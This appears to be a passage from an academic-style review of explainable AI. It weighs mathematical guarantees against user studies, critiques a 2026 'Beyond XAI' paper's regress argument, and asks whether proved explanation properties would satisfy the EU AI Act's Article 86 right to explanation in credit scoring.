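Researchers who want better foundations for explainable AI differ on what those foundations should provide. Bilodeau and colleagues want reliable answers for precise end-tasks, such as telling a refused loan applicant whether a higher income would raise their score. Researchers who use logic want reasons that hold without exception, and Haufe and colleagues want a criterion for correct explanations before anyone designs a method. Theorems can provide all of these once someone states the question mathematically.

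Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as statistics of a function, point out that nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive idea such as importance, because the idea has no formal definition. They describe two kinds of argument that come close, one of which is to show that several independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. Attribution methods fail this test because they give very different answers.

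The other argument starts from properties that any definition of the concept should have, then shows that only one formula has them all. Shapley's uniqueness theorem is an example. The theorem would give SHAP scores a clear meaning only if its axioms expressed what users mean by importance. None of the axioms requires a score to show what would happen to an applicant's result if one feature changed.

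Bordt and colleagues add that many explanations, like statistics, take some expertise to use. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, meaning the person's own picture of how something works. Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on who is asking, why and in what situation. In one of their examples, a rejected applicant receives a list of 100 important features, when the useful fact is that $200 more income would have been enough.

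In another example, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. The counterfactual the bank gives is true of the model, so proving it valid would not expose the omission.

Judging an explanation only by how well it fits a person's mental model is risky, because an explanation can fit well by confirming a mistaken model. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can lead a doctor to follow bad advice from an AI system.

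No theorem about the model alone can establish that an explanation helps a particular person. For instance, if a saliency map correctly highlights a lesion that a radiologist has already found, a proof that the map is faithful would not help her decide whether to order a biopsy. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want tests with people doing real tasks, as well as proofs and automated scores. They would rely on an automated score only after someone has shown that it predicts how well people do the task.

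These demands are compatible because researchers can prove that an explanation answers a question about the model and also test experimentally whether the answer improves someone's decisions.

### Whether theory should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods, though they don't call for a pause in developing methods. They exempt research that studies models' inner workings mainly for scientific understanding.

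Models change quickly and many explanation methods are misleading, so theorists may spend years analysing methods that people are about to abandon. The paper replies that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't defend every theorem. A bound on LIME's sampling error, for example, is useful only as long as people use LIME, while the result of Fokkema and colleagues on recourse covers all attribution methods, including future ones.

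Another objection is that new methods can help developers soon, while foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that well-developed principles bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements, but they offer little evidence for this prediction. Experiments have also exposed serious problems without a theory, as the randomization test did for guided backpropagation.

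Critics can also point out that deep learning methods worked long before there was a theory of them. The reply is that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because models kept getting more accurate on shared benchmarks, while research on explanations has no such signal. This reply is the strongest of the three, and the disagreement between faithfulness scores supports it. But the reply shows only that the field needs a good measure of success, which doesn't have to be a theorem. It could be how often a method finds a planted circuit or correctly answers a precise question about a model.

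The paper ends with a checklist for new work. Authors should define their goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use and evaluate the explanation with people in that setting. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper will meet all five criteria.

### The case for giving up on explanations

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that reforming explainable AI is enough. The group, which includes computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers, objects to post-hoc explanations meant to make users trust complex models. It would keep the same tools for developers who want to study or debug a model.

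The critique lists five assumptions that it considers false:

- Explaining a model's inner workings is necessary or helpful for trust.
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
- Knowledge comes largely from computation on data.
- AI systems can produce reliable knowledge without continuing review by experts.
- Explanations help people trust a system to the right degree.

The last of these assumptions has the strongest evidence against it. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased model with explanations. That figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it shows that the explanations didn't prevent the drop in accuracy, but not that they contributed to it. The theorems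 in earlier sections don't depend on any of the five assumptions.

The critique also describes two paradoxes. One is that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated to understand, while a simple one is incomplete or false. This is a problem for someone who wants to understand the whole model, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "The nearest accepted income is £45,000" is short and may be exactly right.

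The other paradox is the critique's strongest argument, because if it were valid, no better method could escape it. Someone uses a simpler model $M_2$ to explain a complex model $M_1$. If $M_2$ matches $M_1$ completely and faithfully, $M_1$ is already understandable and needs no explanation. If $M_2$ doesn't match, nobody knows how the two are related, so a third model has to explain the relation. The third model raises the same problem, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

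The second half of the argument fails for a model as small as AND. The linear fit from the first section, $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, is off by exactly 1/4 at each of the four inputs. The relation between the two models is completely known, so no third model is needed to describe it. For larger models, a proved bound on the error would also end the regress, although it would describe the relation less exactly.

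The first half of the argument doesn't reveal a contradiction either. Suppose a network classifies points by their distance from a centre, but its developers don't know this. Once someone discovers the rule and proves that it always gives the same label as the network, the developers need no further explanation, but they did need that one. The argument also lacks the self-reference that produces Russell's paradox.

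A weaker version of the argument holds. Most simplified models come without a known error, so users can't tell where the models go wrong. Afroogh and colleagues rightly add that an expert's approval doesn't make a false explanation true. Both points are good reasons to prove error bounds.

The critique's alternative is for experts to verify a system's outputs, so that users can rely on it as patients rely on acetaminophen, whose mechanism scientists don't fully understand. This works best when the correct answer eventually becomes known, but a bank usually never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An applicant also couldn't learn from a certificate of overall accuracy why the bank refused their loan, which EU law may entitle them to know.

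### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions from the organisation that made them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The organisation must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right is subject to exceptions in EU and national law, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

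Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. It didn't postpone Article 86, but the right that article grants depends on the classification, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

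Under the same regulation, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could therefore argue that it owes applicants no explanation under Article 86.

Guarantees matter in this setting because applicants usually can't query the model, and the bank has an interest in what it tells them. But Article 86 doesn't mention any mathematical property, so the bank doesn't have to prove anything about its explanation, and a proof wouldn't automatically satisfy the law.

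| Proved property | What a refused applicant would learn | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to the output minus its average | How one formula divides up the difference | Which facts settled the result, and what would change it |
| Nearest counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the model's output | Other changes that the applicant could make more easily |
| Sufficient reason | Facts that settled the output whatever the other features were | Other facts that would also have settled it |
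| Cryptographic proof of correct calculation | The bank computed the explanation from the model it had committed to | Whether the explanation is true of the model |

A sufficient reason comes closest to "the main elements", at least when the bank follows the model's output. But a bank can choose which sufficient reason to report. Suppose its model refuses every woman and everyone with an income below £45,000. For a woman who earns £30,000, her income and her sex are each a sufficient reason for the refusal. The bank could hide the discrimination by reporting only her income, with a valid proof that no smaller reason exists.

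*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The woman in the example could not do this if she knew only about her income. A proof that the bank had listed every subset-minimal sufficient reason would solve this problem, as long as the bank also proved that it used the same model for her decision. The list may be short enough to read for a small decision tree, but for a large model it could be far too long to be clear. The bank may also object to such precision because, as Martens and colleagues point out, an exact counterfactual can reveal its confidential income threshold.

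Even a complete list would cover only the model, and Article 86 also requires an account of the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the score and could overrule it. No theorem about the model can establish this, so the bank would have to document it separately. None of the properties in the table would satisfy Article 86 by itself.
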